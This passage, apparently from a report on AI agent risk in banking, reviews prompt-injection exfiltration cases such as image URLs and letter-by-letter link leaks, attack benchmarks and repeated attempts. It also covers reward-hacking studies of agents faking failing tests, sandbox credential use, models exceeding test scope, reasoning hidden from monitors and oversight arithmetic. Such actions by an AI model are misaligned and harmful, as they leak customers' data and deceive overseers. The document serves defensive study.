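Researchers have found many working attacks of this kind in products that companies already use. In June 2025, Willison listed more than a dozen affected products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. He cites the Microsoft flaw, known as EchoLeak, as one of several exploits that researchers had reported in the preceding weeks, and mentions no theft of customer data. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws on his list, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave.

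Data often leaves through channels that people don't think of as sending a message. In September 2025, the security company Noma reported a flaw in Salesforce's AI agent. An attacker could put instructions in the public form that companies use to collect sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent put other people's email addresses inside the web address of an image. Displaying the image sent those email addresses to whoever owned the website hosting it.

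Salesforce allowed images only from trusted websites, but the registration of one trusted domain had expired. The researchers bought the domain to demonstrate the flaw, and data from Salesforce's system arrived in their server logs.

In another 2025 demonstration, white text in a PDF led an agent in the office software Notion to put client names and revenues into a web search. In July 2026, Willison described an attack on the Claude chatbot. Claude could visit only web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the chatbot spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links one letter at a time. Anthropic has since closed this route.

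These cases are strong evidence that the flaws exist but weak evidence of how often criminals use them, because all of them are researchers' demonstrations. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to such an attack. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed or unpublished, since an agent's final message to its user may not mention everything it did. The most relevant case for financial firms is still the life insurer whose testers manipulated agents into attempting unauthorised access.

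The invoice agent could leak data through any outgoing channel, so a bank needs to count all of them. Removing the agent's email account would still leave the bank exposed if the agent could run web searches or load images.

### What attack tests have measured

Early tests used fixed attacks. The best known, AgentDojo (2024), gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated settings, including banking, and plants an attacker's instruction in the text that a tool returns. It scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately because an agent can complete both. A customer whose bill was paid correctly might therefore have no reason to look for a second payment to the attacker.

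The AI company Reflection recently ran an adapted version on its own Beam model and ten others, all of them open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model faced 949 attacks (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026, *Beam Model Technical Report*). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 resisted every one. The attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against Beam, 32.5% against GPT-OSS-120B and 43.4% against Inkling 1T. A bank's choice of model therefore makes a large difference to how often such attacks succeed.

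A short warning also makes attacks less likely to succeed. When the researchers told the agent to treat everything its tools returned as data and never as instructions, the attack success rate against Inkling fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, with no loss in ordinary performance. Against GPT-OSS-120B, it fell to 5.2%. Every bank should use this defence, since it is easy to add.

But every attack in this test followed the same template, a message posing as the user, and no attacker adjusted it after a failure. Reflection also hired the security company Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the system eventually found a successful attack in most scenarios. The software around the model was different, so these results aren't strictly comparable with the 3.1%. Even so, the 3.1% doesn't measure how well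 Beam would withstand a serious attacker.

Gray Swan also tested agents against human attackers in a public competition in late 2025, which it ran with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In one, attackers had to use a marketing email to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

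An attack normally counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Automatic checks looked for the action, and a language model scored the reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

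Agents that call tools, like the invoice agent, were the most vulnerable group, at 4.8%. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and the correlation was too weak to rule out chance. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more, so a bank shouldn't assume the most capable model is the safest.

The competition gave attackers advantages that a criminal would lack. They could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks in which the agent reads the attacker's text and responds in a single turn. An attack that builds up over several exchanges could succeed more often. The rates also don't measure poisoned memory, because the attacker's text always arrived in the same session as the harm.

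Newer results also depend on the type of attack. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average of 3.77%, roughly 75 times as high, for indirect attacks, which arrive through emails, files or tools. The invoice agent is mainly exposed to indirect attacks, so a bank that accepted the lower figure from a vendor would be relying on the wrong test.

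A criminal who wants the invoice agent to pay the wrong account may do better with a plausible false statement than with a hidden command. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks hidden in synthetic documents that models used to produce compliance records. The average success rate was 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o and 89.7% against a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Against GPT-4o, attempts to extract data succeeded 40% of the time, while attempts to make it falsify the record succeeded every time.

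### Have better models and filters solved the problem?

There is much more reason for optimism about preventing these attacks than there was a year ago. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

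Filters add a second layer of defense. Auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, scans the results that tools return for malicious instructions. A separate classifier, a program trained to sort actions into safe and unsafe, then checks each action against the user's request. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. The comparable success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its own automatic reviewer, was 5.83%.

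The filter also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where human testers refused only 13.6%. An invoice agent with a filter like this would be safer than one that relied on an inattentive clerk.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is impressive, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the attempts had been independent samples of the attacks a bank will face, the true rate would very likely be below about 0.4%. But they were repeats of only 72 scenarios, and zero successes across those is compatible with a weakness in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. The attackers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and not against the filter itself.

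Willison responded by asking for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any such filter could catch a software package that looks routine but steals data once the agent installs it. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of every five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that a determined researcher could find a reliable attack that the 72 scenarios had missed.

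Anthropic doesn't claim that the filter removes the risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Auto mode protects a coding tool, so a bank would have to test a filter again on invoices and payments, where a dangerous payment to a supplier looks the same as a normal one.

### Repeated attempts

A low attack success rate may not protect an agent if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the 2025 competition, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 139 attempts, which would cost almost nothing to send as emails.

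Real attempts aren't independent, so repeated attacks succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for strong attacks on that model in a Gray Swan benchmark. The table compares them with the formula's predictions, which are based on the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
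|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The gap at 100 attempts probably means that some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so extra attempts at them achieve little. But 63% is still far too high for an agent that handles payments. The next model, Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern when it operated a computer screen. According to VentureBeat, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

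Attacks on later models succeed less often, though the rate still depends on the setting and the safeguards. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic measured an adaptive attacker's single-attempt success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding at 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The 2.0% rate against Opus 5 over 15 attempts would have been remarkably low in 2025, but it is an average over test scenarios, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness in a single bank's agent.

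A live bank is harder to attack than a test system in some ways. Each failed email leaves a trace, and a bank that notices several attempts from one sender can block that sender. The attacker may also learn little from a failure, since the agent might not reply. If staff review blocked attempts promptly, an attacker may get five tries instead of 139. With a 0.5% chance of success per try, that would cut the chance of at least one success from about 50% to about 2.5%.

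However, attackers can practise elsewhere. Many banks' agents will run on models that anyone can rent or download, so a criminal can build a rough copy of the invoice agent and send the bank only an attack that already works on the copy. Practising on a different model can also help. In the competition data, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Practising on a weak model was much less useful. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

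Willison argues that in web security, stopping 95% or even 99% of attacks is a failing grade, because attackers will look for the rest. That standard is too strict for some of the invoice agent's work. A good model with a filter is probably enough protection against an attacker getting an invoice filed in the wrong folder, since a clerk can move it back. The standard is about right for customer records and large payments, where one successful attack can do lasting harm. For those, the bank should rely on a database that returns only "match" or "no match" and a payment system that holds every transfer to a new account, because these limits work equally well however many times an attacker tries.

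## Agents that pursue the wrong goal or make mistakes

An invoice agent can send money to the wrong account even without an attacker. A hold on payments to new accounts would stop such a payment whatever its cause. But the bank also has to fix the agent, and the right fix depends on whether it misread an instruction, exploited a loophole in how the bank measures the agent's work, or knowingly broke a rule.

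### One payment, three explanations

Suppose the bank tells the agent to pay invoices within two days, but never to pay a new account until the customer has confirmed it. The payment system enforces the second rule only by checking that the "customer confirmed" field contains a date before it releases the money. The printing firm's £4,800 invoice arrives with a new account number. The agent writes to the customer, whose mailbox sends an automatic reply thanking the bank for its message. The agent then enters that day's date in the field and queues the payment.

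The agent may have misread the reply as a confirmation. In that case, it was pursuing the bank's goal but got a fact wrong.

The agent may instead have exploited a loophole, which is known as reward hacking. Any date in the field releases the payment, so the agent could meet the two-day target by entering one, whether or not it was correct.

Or the agent may have broken the rule knowingly. For example, it might write in its working notes that the customer has not confirmed, so the rule forbids payment, but that it will pay anyway because the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries. "Knowingly" here means only that the rule was in the model's input, the model's output applied it to this case, and the agent still broke it. Reward hacking can also be a knowing breach, if the agent uses a loophole that its instructions expressly forbid.

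In all three cases, the bank's log would show the same entries: a record looked up, a message sent, a reply received, a date entered and a payment queued. The model's written reasoning might help tell the cases apart if the bank kept it, but Vaid (2026) cautions in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that such reasoning can omit the actual causes of a model's behaviour.

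The bank would learn more by running the same invoice through a test copy of the agent many times and changing one thing at a time. If the payments stop when the bank adds an instruction that automatic replies don't count, the agent probably misread the reply. If they stop when the bank drops the two-day target, the target was probably the cause. If only removing the supplier's threat stops them, the agent was probably putting the customer's deliveries ahead of the rule.

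### Is misalignment a kind of error?

The FSB puts misalignment and plain error under one heading, "erroneous actions", and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Either can send a customer's money to the wrong account, an examiner can't tell from the log which one did, and a shared heading encourages controls that work whatever the cause.

However, plain errors and misalignment show up differently in checks. An agent that misreads replies at random will wrongly hold some invoices and wrongly pay others, and the bank will receive complaints about both. If an agent exploits the date field, its only errors are wrongful payments, and the bank's figures improve because more invoices are paid on time with every field complete. A clerk who reviews a random sample would still catch it, but only by phoning the customers, because the field itself would look correct.

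The FSB's footnote on reward hacking describes an AI system finding a shortcut in its "reward function", the formula that scores a model's attempts during training. The footnote doesn't make clear that an agent at work in a bank usually has no reward function. The agent may instead have picked up a habit of satisfying checks during training, which it then applies to the bank's targets and automatic checks. A bank can rarely retrain a model it has bought, but it can change the targets and fix the checks.

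The FSB's grouping is adequate for counting losses but is little help in deciding how to fix the failures. A bank that treated the date field as an accuracy problem might buy a more capable model, which could be better at finding loopholes.

### Plain mistakes

The FSB's draft includes one of the few published accuracy figures from a bank. A medium-sized commercial bank uses generative AI to extract figures from small businesses' financial documents and to draft credit proposals. The tool extracted data with more than 80% accuracy, and it matched manual review at spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud in every test case. The FSB doesn't say how the bank measured accuracy or how many cases it tested.

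That accuracy is tolerable in a draft that a credit officer will read. If the invoice agent extracted data with the same accuracy and paid without review, up to one in five payments could be wrong. Invoices are simpler than company accounts, and newer models probably do much better, but a bank would need to measure its own agent's accuracy before removing the clerk.

More capable models still misread instructions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model completed some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could do, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. These results suggest that errors will occur in nuanced rules such as "pay the undisputed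 part of a disputed invoice unless the contract says otherwise". They can't be used to predict a bank's error rate, because METR's tasks are much harder than paying an invoice.

Some mistakes are also hard for a reviewer to see. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the newer Mythos 5.2 during a biology exercise. For example, the model cited research that was only superficially relevant. A clerk will notice a missing account number more easily than a well-written but mistaken reason for paying.

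An agent can also do harm because people have given it false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The simplest explanation is therefore that the models mistook the real systems for simulated ones, though they could still have ignored signs that the systems were real.

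A bank could easily make the same mistake. If staff told the invoice agent it was working on a test queue but connected it to the live one, the agent would send real money while following its instructions. Keeping live credentials off test systems prevents this without relying on the agent to notice the error.

Anthropic's search for such cases also shows that they are hard to find afterwards. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but did not cover a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found the same four and nothing else of similar severity.

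### Cheating on a faulty check

Vaid's study, published in November 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on how agents behave when a check is faulty. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The agents were not allowed to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task properly was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, usually by having its program return the expected wrong answer.

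When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submitted code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the rise to one sentence in the team instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence.

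The sentence only explained how the check worked and didn't permit cheating. A bank might similarly tell its agent that payments are released once the confirmation field contains a date.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still copied it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The record nearly always labelled the cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

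The cheating agents don't fit neatly into just one of the three explanations. They exploited a loophole in violation of an explicit rule. But their written reasoning often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason to copy, so they may have misread "accepted" as permission. Vaid tested this on GPT-4.1 by adding a note that the record was for information only, and cheating fell only from 86% to 80%. A note that the test was faulty cut it to 44%.

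Measurements inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, suggest that it partly mistook an accepted cheat for permission to cheat. Vaid built a scale on which 0 matched the model's internal state when it worked alone and 1 matched its state when told that cheating was allowed. Seeing an accepted cheat moved the state to 0.49. The same cheat without a label moved it to 0.35, so the example alone accounted for much of the shift. Vaid's other, simpler explanation is that the record showed agents a method that worked when every honest attempt had failed.

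Cheating varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. But another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a bank can't assume that choosing a particular developer will prevent cheating.

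Some results are reassuring. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat sharply reduced cheating if the cheat had not yet been recorded as accepted. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In a separate test, Vaid built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

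Vaid tested the agents only on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, an existing set that no honest program can pass, and planted the first cheat in most experiments. Four fifths of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The use of impossible problems is a minor limitation for banks, because their software has many checks that an honest clerk sometimes can't satisfy, such as a compulsory field for information that nobody has. The reliance on programming is a more serious limitation, because nobody knows whether a model that fakes a test result would also fake a customer's confirmation.

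Agents can also start cheating without anyone planting the first example. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found that it could make an unproven claim trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The automatic checker accepted the result. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

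In real incidents, it is harder to tell how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board. They probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may only have helped agents that would have misbehaved anyway. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

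The invoice agent's memory of past payments plays the same role as the shared record. If it shows that an invented date led to a released payment, later runs may invent dates too. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. A bank could phone a random sample of customers to check payments before they enter the agent's memory as good examples, and leave out any that fail.

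### Agents that go beyond their limits

Developers also test whether an agent will use access that nobody meant it to have. Anthropic ran its models in a sandbox (a closed test environment) that it had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in the November results, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

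The rate fell from 39% to 3.1% in only about five months. Both figures indicate how often a model uses an opening when there is one. They don't estimate how often an agent would break out of a well-built system, because the weakness was deliberate. For a bank, the opening might be a payroll password left in a folder that the invoice agent can read. The bank should expect an agent with a 39% rate to use the password eventually, and it shouldn't leave the password there even if the rate is 3.1%.

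The newer figure could also make the model look safer than it is, because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

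A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well, in which case it would behave worse in live use than its test results suggest. But a model that believes nothing is real may also take less care, which could have contributed to the four incidents in which Claude attacked real systems.

A British case is harder to attribute to a faulty set-up. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

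That is about one run in five. The model may have misunderstood the scope or pursued the data regardless of it, and the count alone doesn't show which. A bank's agent would normally have the safeguards switched on and would not be doing a hacking task, but it would have the same kind of incentive whenever the permitted way to finish a job was blocked and another was open.

### How far an agent resembles a rogue employee

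Security specialists often compare a misaligned agent to a rogue employee. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls such an agent an "agentic insider threat" and describes the human analogy as "precise". According to the survey, the most dangerous insiders are people who have sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. They do valuable work and pass audits until an unfamiliar situation exposes the difference.

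The invoice agent is partly comparable to a clerk. It has legitimate credentials, so the payment system accepts its requests and it doesn't need to break in. It can read the procedures and past payments, and may learn which checks are thorough and which only confirm that a field is filled in. Banks already divide sensitive work so that no clerk can both change an account number and release a payment, and the same division limits what an agent can do.

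A bank can watch for staff with a motive to cause harm, such as gambling debts or a grudge, but an AI agent that processes invoices has neither. If the agent pursues the wrong goal, the cause is more likely to be its training, its instructions or the target the bank gave it, so the bank should examine those.

Deterrence is also unreliable, because penalising bad behaviour in training, the nearest equivalent to the threat of dismissal, can backfire. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a model's reasoning for signs of cheating and the training penalised any it detected. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

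The biggest difference between agents and human staff is that agents can be identical copies. Many banks make staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks of leave, because fraud often comes to light when someone else does the job. Replacing the invoice agent with a copy for two weeks would probably reveal nothing, because the copy would enter the same false dates. But a bank can give a copy the same invoice a thousand times to find out what triggers the behaviour, which it could not do with a suspected clerk.

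Copies of the same model may be good at checking one another. In Vaid's experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats by agents running on the same model as the reviewer. A second copy can therefore catch breaches of a clear written rule if that is its job. It would probably do worse at catching misreadings, because both copies may misread the same sentence in the same way.

Real models often fail evaluations, as Mythos 5 did in 39% of Anthropic's scenarios, so a bank that skipped testing before deployment would miss agents it could have caught. The survey's stronger conclusion, that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider, follows from its definition of the term, which covers only agents that behave correctly under evaluation.

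### Is misalignment still speculative for banks?

Sceptics can reasonably argue that banks have more pressing worries. The evidence comes mostly from tests of programming, mathematics and hacking, several of which were designed to provoke bad behaviour. Banks' agents have narrower tasks, and the fraud agent in the FSB's example can't apply a rule without human approval. The newest models also misbehave much less than those of mid-2026.

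Developers' own assessments partly support the sceptic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of the models than through Anthropic's own use. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the cybersecurity incidents had made the company less certain. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic's risk assessments, tentatively agreed in November that the risk remained low.

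However, a bank would worry about harm far short of "catastrophic". For example, an agent that invents confirmation dates for a month could cost customers a great deal of money. Narrow access limits the damage such an agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to exploit a faulty check. The life insurer's test also shows that at least one financial firm's agents would overstep their limits when pushed.

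The sceptic is probably right to doubt that a bank's agent would hide a hostile plan for months. None of the evidence here comes close to showing that. But banks should plan for reward hacking now, because released models have done it under ordinary instructions, and banks create the conditions for it whenever they combine a target with a weak automatic check.

A bank can also test, with little effort, whether its agent cheats in this way. It could give the agent several dozen invoices that each need a confirmation no customer will send, then count how often the agent reports the problem and how often it fills in the confirmation field anyway. In Vaid's experiments, the rate of cheating ranged from zero to nearly every case depending on the model, so the bank should run the test before it chooses a model and again whenever the supplier changes it.

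## What scale adds: speed, numbers and shared suppliers

Supervisors often warn that the risk from agents grows with scale. Scale can mean one agent taking many actions in a short time, one bank running many copies of an agent, or many banks relying on the same model or supplier. If the invoice agent enters one false confirmation date, a clerk can phone the customer and perhaps recover the money, but the bank may not have enough clerks to make the calls if 200 copies of the agent do the same thing all morning.

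Speed, numbers and shared suppliers need different defences. A limit of 40 payments an hour would stop a single runaway invoice agent, but not 200 copies that each make 30 payments an hour, so the bank would also need a limit on their combined total. Neither limit would help if an outage at the model's supplier stopped invoice agents at a dozen banks.

### How many harmful actions come before a halt

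Suppose a bank runs 200 agents and each takes 30 actions an hour. If 2% of the actions are harmful and staff need four hours to notice the problem and stop the agents, the number of harmful actions is

200 × 30 × 0.02 × 4 = 480.

These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real bank.

The bank could instead have a person check every action before it takes effect. At two minutes each, one reviewer can check 30 actions an hour, so the bank would need 200 reviewers, one for each agent. Few banks would then have much reason to use agents.

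Since the four numbers are multiplied together, halving any of them halves the harm. How much the bank can reduce the harm therefore depends on how far it can realistically change each one.

| Change | Harmful actions before the halt |
|---|---|
| None | 480 |
| 1% of actions are harmful instead of 2% | 240 |
| 100 agents instead of 200, doing half the work | 240 |
| Fixed rules block 90% of harmful actions | 48 |
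| Staff detect and halt in 15 minutes instead of 4 hours | 30 |

Faster detection helps most here. To reach 30 through accuracy alone, the bank would have to cut the share of harmful actions from 2% to 0.125%.

Detection can also take few reviewers. In an annex to its June draft, the FSB describes a firm that monitors its agent by regularly reviewing a sample of its activities. If two reviewers checked a random 1% of the 6,000 actions an hour, they would find the first harmful one after about 50 minutes on average, by which time about 100 harmful actions would have happened. A lower error rate would delay the first discovery, but the average would still be about 100 harmful actions, because a 1% sample catches one in a hundred. Checking 5% would reduce the number to about 20 but take ten reviewers.

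This assumes that a reviewer can recognise a harmful action in two minutes, but a false confirmation date can't be recognised that quickly. Speed also helps less when the harm is permanent. The bank may be able to recall a payment after 15 minutes but not a leaked customer record, so the fixed rules are the better choice for confidential data.

A bank may not know how many agents it has, and staff can't halt an agent that nobody has recorded. The FSB warns of "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees adopt without permission. Some agents also create sub-agents to do parts of a job.

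### Why an average error rate can mislead

If the agents' errors were independent, the four-hour total would nearly always fall between about 430 and 530. A bank could plan for that by keeping enough staff to correct 500 payments.

But copies of an agent share a model, a set of instructions and often a document library, so they are likely to fail together. The same 2% average could come from 49 four-hour periods with no harmful actions and one in which every action was harmful. That one period would produce 24,000 harmful actions, instead of the 480 the bank had planned for in each period. Real agents will usually fall between these extremes.

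A single cause could affect every copy of an agent, such as an error in the shared instructions or a poisoned document that every copy retrieves. The cause could also be a change made by a supplier. The FSB notes that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice, and that returning to the earlier version can be difficult or impossible. An agent that passed the bank's tests in March may therefore be running on a different model in April.

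Shared faults are at least easier to spot and repair. If every action were wrong, two reviewers checking one action a minute would see the problem almost immediately, and one correction to the instructions could fix all 200 copies. The bank can also limit the damage by trying each change on ten copies first. A fault that made every action harmful would then cause 300 harmful actions an hour instead of 6,000.

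### The forms of human oversight

The FSB lists six forms of oversight, which differ mainly in when a person becomes involved.

With a **human in the loop**, a person approves every decision. The FSB considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. For the invoice agent, a clerk would release every payment.

With a **human on the loop**, the agent works alone and a person steps in periodically or when a signal, such as a low confidence score, calls for it. This saves a lot of time but relies on the signal to reveal errors. An agent that mistakes an automatic reply for a confirmation may have a high confidence score, which would not prompt anyone to step in.

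A **human in command** decides how much autonomy the agent has and sets its limits, without approving individual decisions. The FSB intends this form of oversight for highly autonomous systems such as agents. For example, a manager might let the invoice agent pay known accounts but forbid it to edit customer records.

**AI in the loop** means that AI watches for problems and alerts people, who remain in control. A **kill switch** lets people halt the system or restrict what it does. **Contestability** lets customers appeal decisions, such as a refused loan, but an appeal can correct a mistake only after the customer has noticed it.

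Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, shares the FSB's view that people cannot practically monitor agents' decisions in real time. At the end of June, she said that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic", according to teiss's *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*.

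The arithmetic favors risk-based approval triggers, but only compared with requiring approval for every action. Suppose a bank requires approval for payments to new accounts and other risky steps, and these make up 5% of the agents' actions. Ten reviewers could check them all. If that 5% contained 90% of the harmful actions and the reviewers caught every one, only 48 harmful actions would get through in four hours. So the triggers in the FSB's final report, which The Express Tribune described, are more useful than a general call for more oversight.

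Some banks are also cautious about letting agents work alone for long periods. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, publicly described plans to deploy agents in 2026 that could run for hours, but said longer-running agents were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns. It also reports that the Singaporean bank DBS has worked on a "control plane" for agents in tasks such as preparing credit memos.

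### When approval becomes a habit

Reviewers reduce harm only if they refuse harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the bank hired 200 reviewers who did no better, about 415 of the 480 harmful actions would still go through. Trained reviewers would probably do better, but the bank should measure how much better.

The FSB says overseers need the ability, the authority and the incentive to intervene. A clerk judged on approvals per hour has an incentive not to intervene. The FSB suggests rewarding the quality of decisions instead.

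An unbroken run of approvals is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when harmful actions are more common. If 2% of actions are harmful, a clerk who checks 240 in a day should see about five harmful ones. A careful clerk would have a day with no refusals less than once in a hundred days, so such a day would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. If only 0.1% are harmful, a careful clerk would refuse nothing on almost four days out of five, so a day with no refusals would be very weak evidence.

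Better agents therefore make careless reviewers harder to find. A bank can still find them by planting false payments in the queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and counting how many each reviewer refuses. The bank must set its payment system to block any planted payments that reviewers approve.

### Using AI to watch AI

Supervisors are considering automated monitoring for their own work as well as for banks. The Asian Banker reports that some IOSCO members are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems, which IOSCO calls "AI as a judge".

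Suppose a monitor reads all 6,000 actions an hour, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 167 alerts an hour, of which 108 would be correct. Six people could check those alerts, whereas checking every action would take 200. The monitor would miss 12 harmful actions an hour.

A monitor can share the agent's weaknesses, especially if both run on the same model. If the monitor reads an invoice that contains a hidden instruction, the instruction may steer the monitor too. A bank that doubts the agent also seems to gain little by relying on a second AI system to check it.

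An AI monitor can still be useful when it shares weaknesses with the agent it checks. Its job is easier than the agent's, because it can compare a finished action with a written rule. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat by agents that ran on the same model. The bank can also use a different model for the monitor and show it the proposed payment and the customer's record, but not the supplier's email. People can check a random sample of the actions the monitor passed to find what it misses.

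False alarms may be the bigger problem in the long run. If only 0.1% of the agents' actions were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 65 alerts an hour, 60 of them false. Clerks who see so many false alerts will probably start dismissing real ones too. Ordinary software is better for tasks that need no judgement, such as counting payments to one account.

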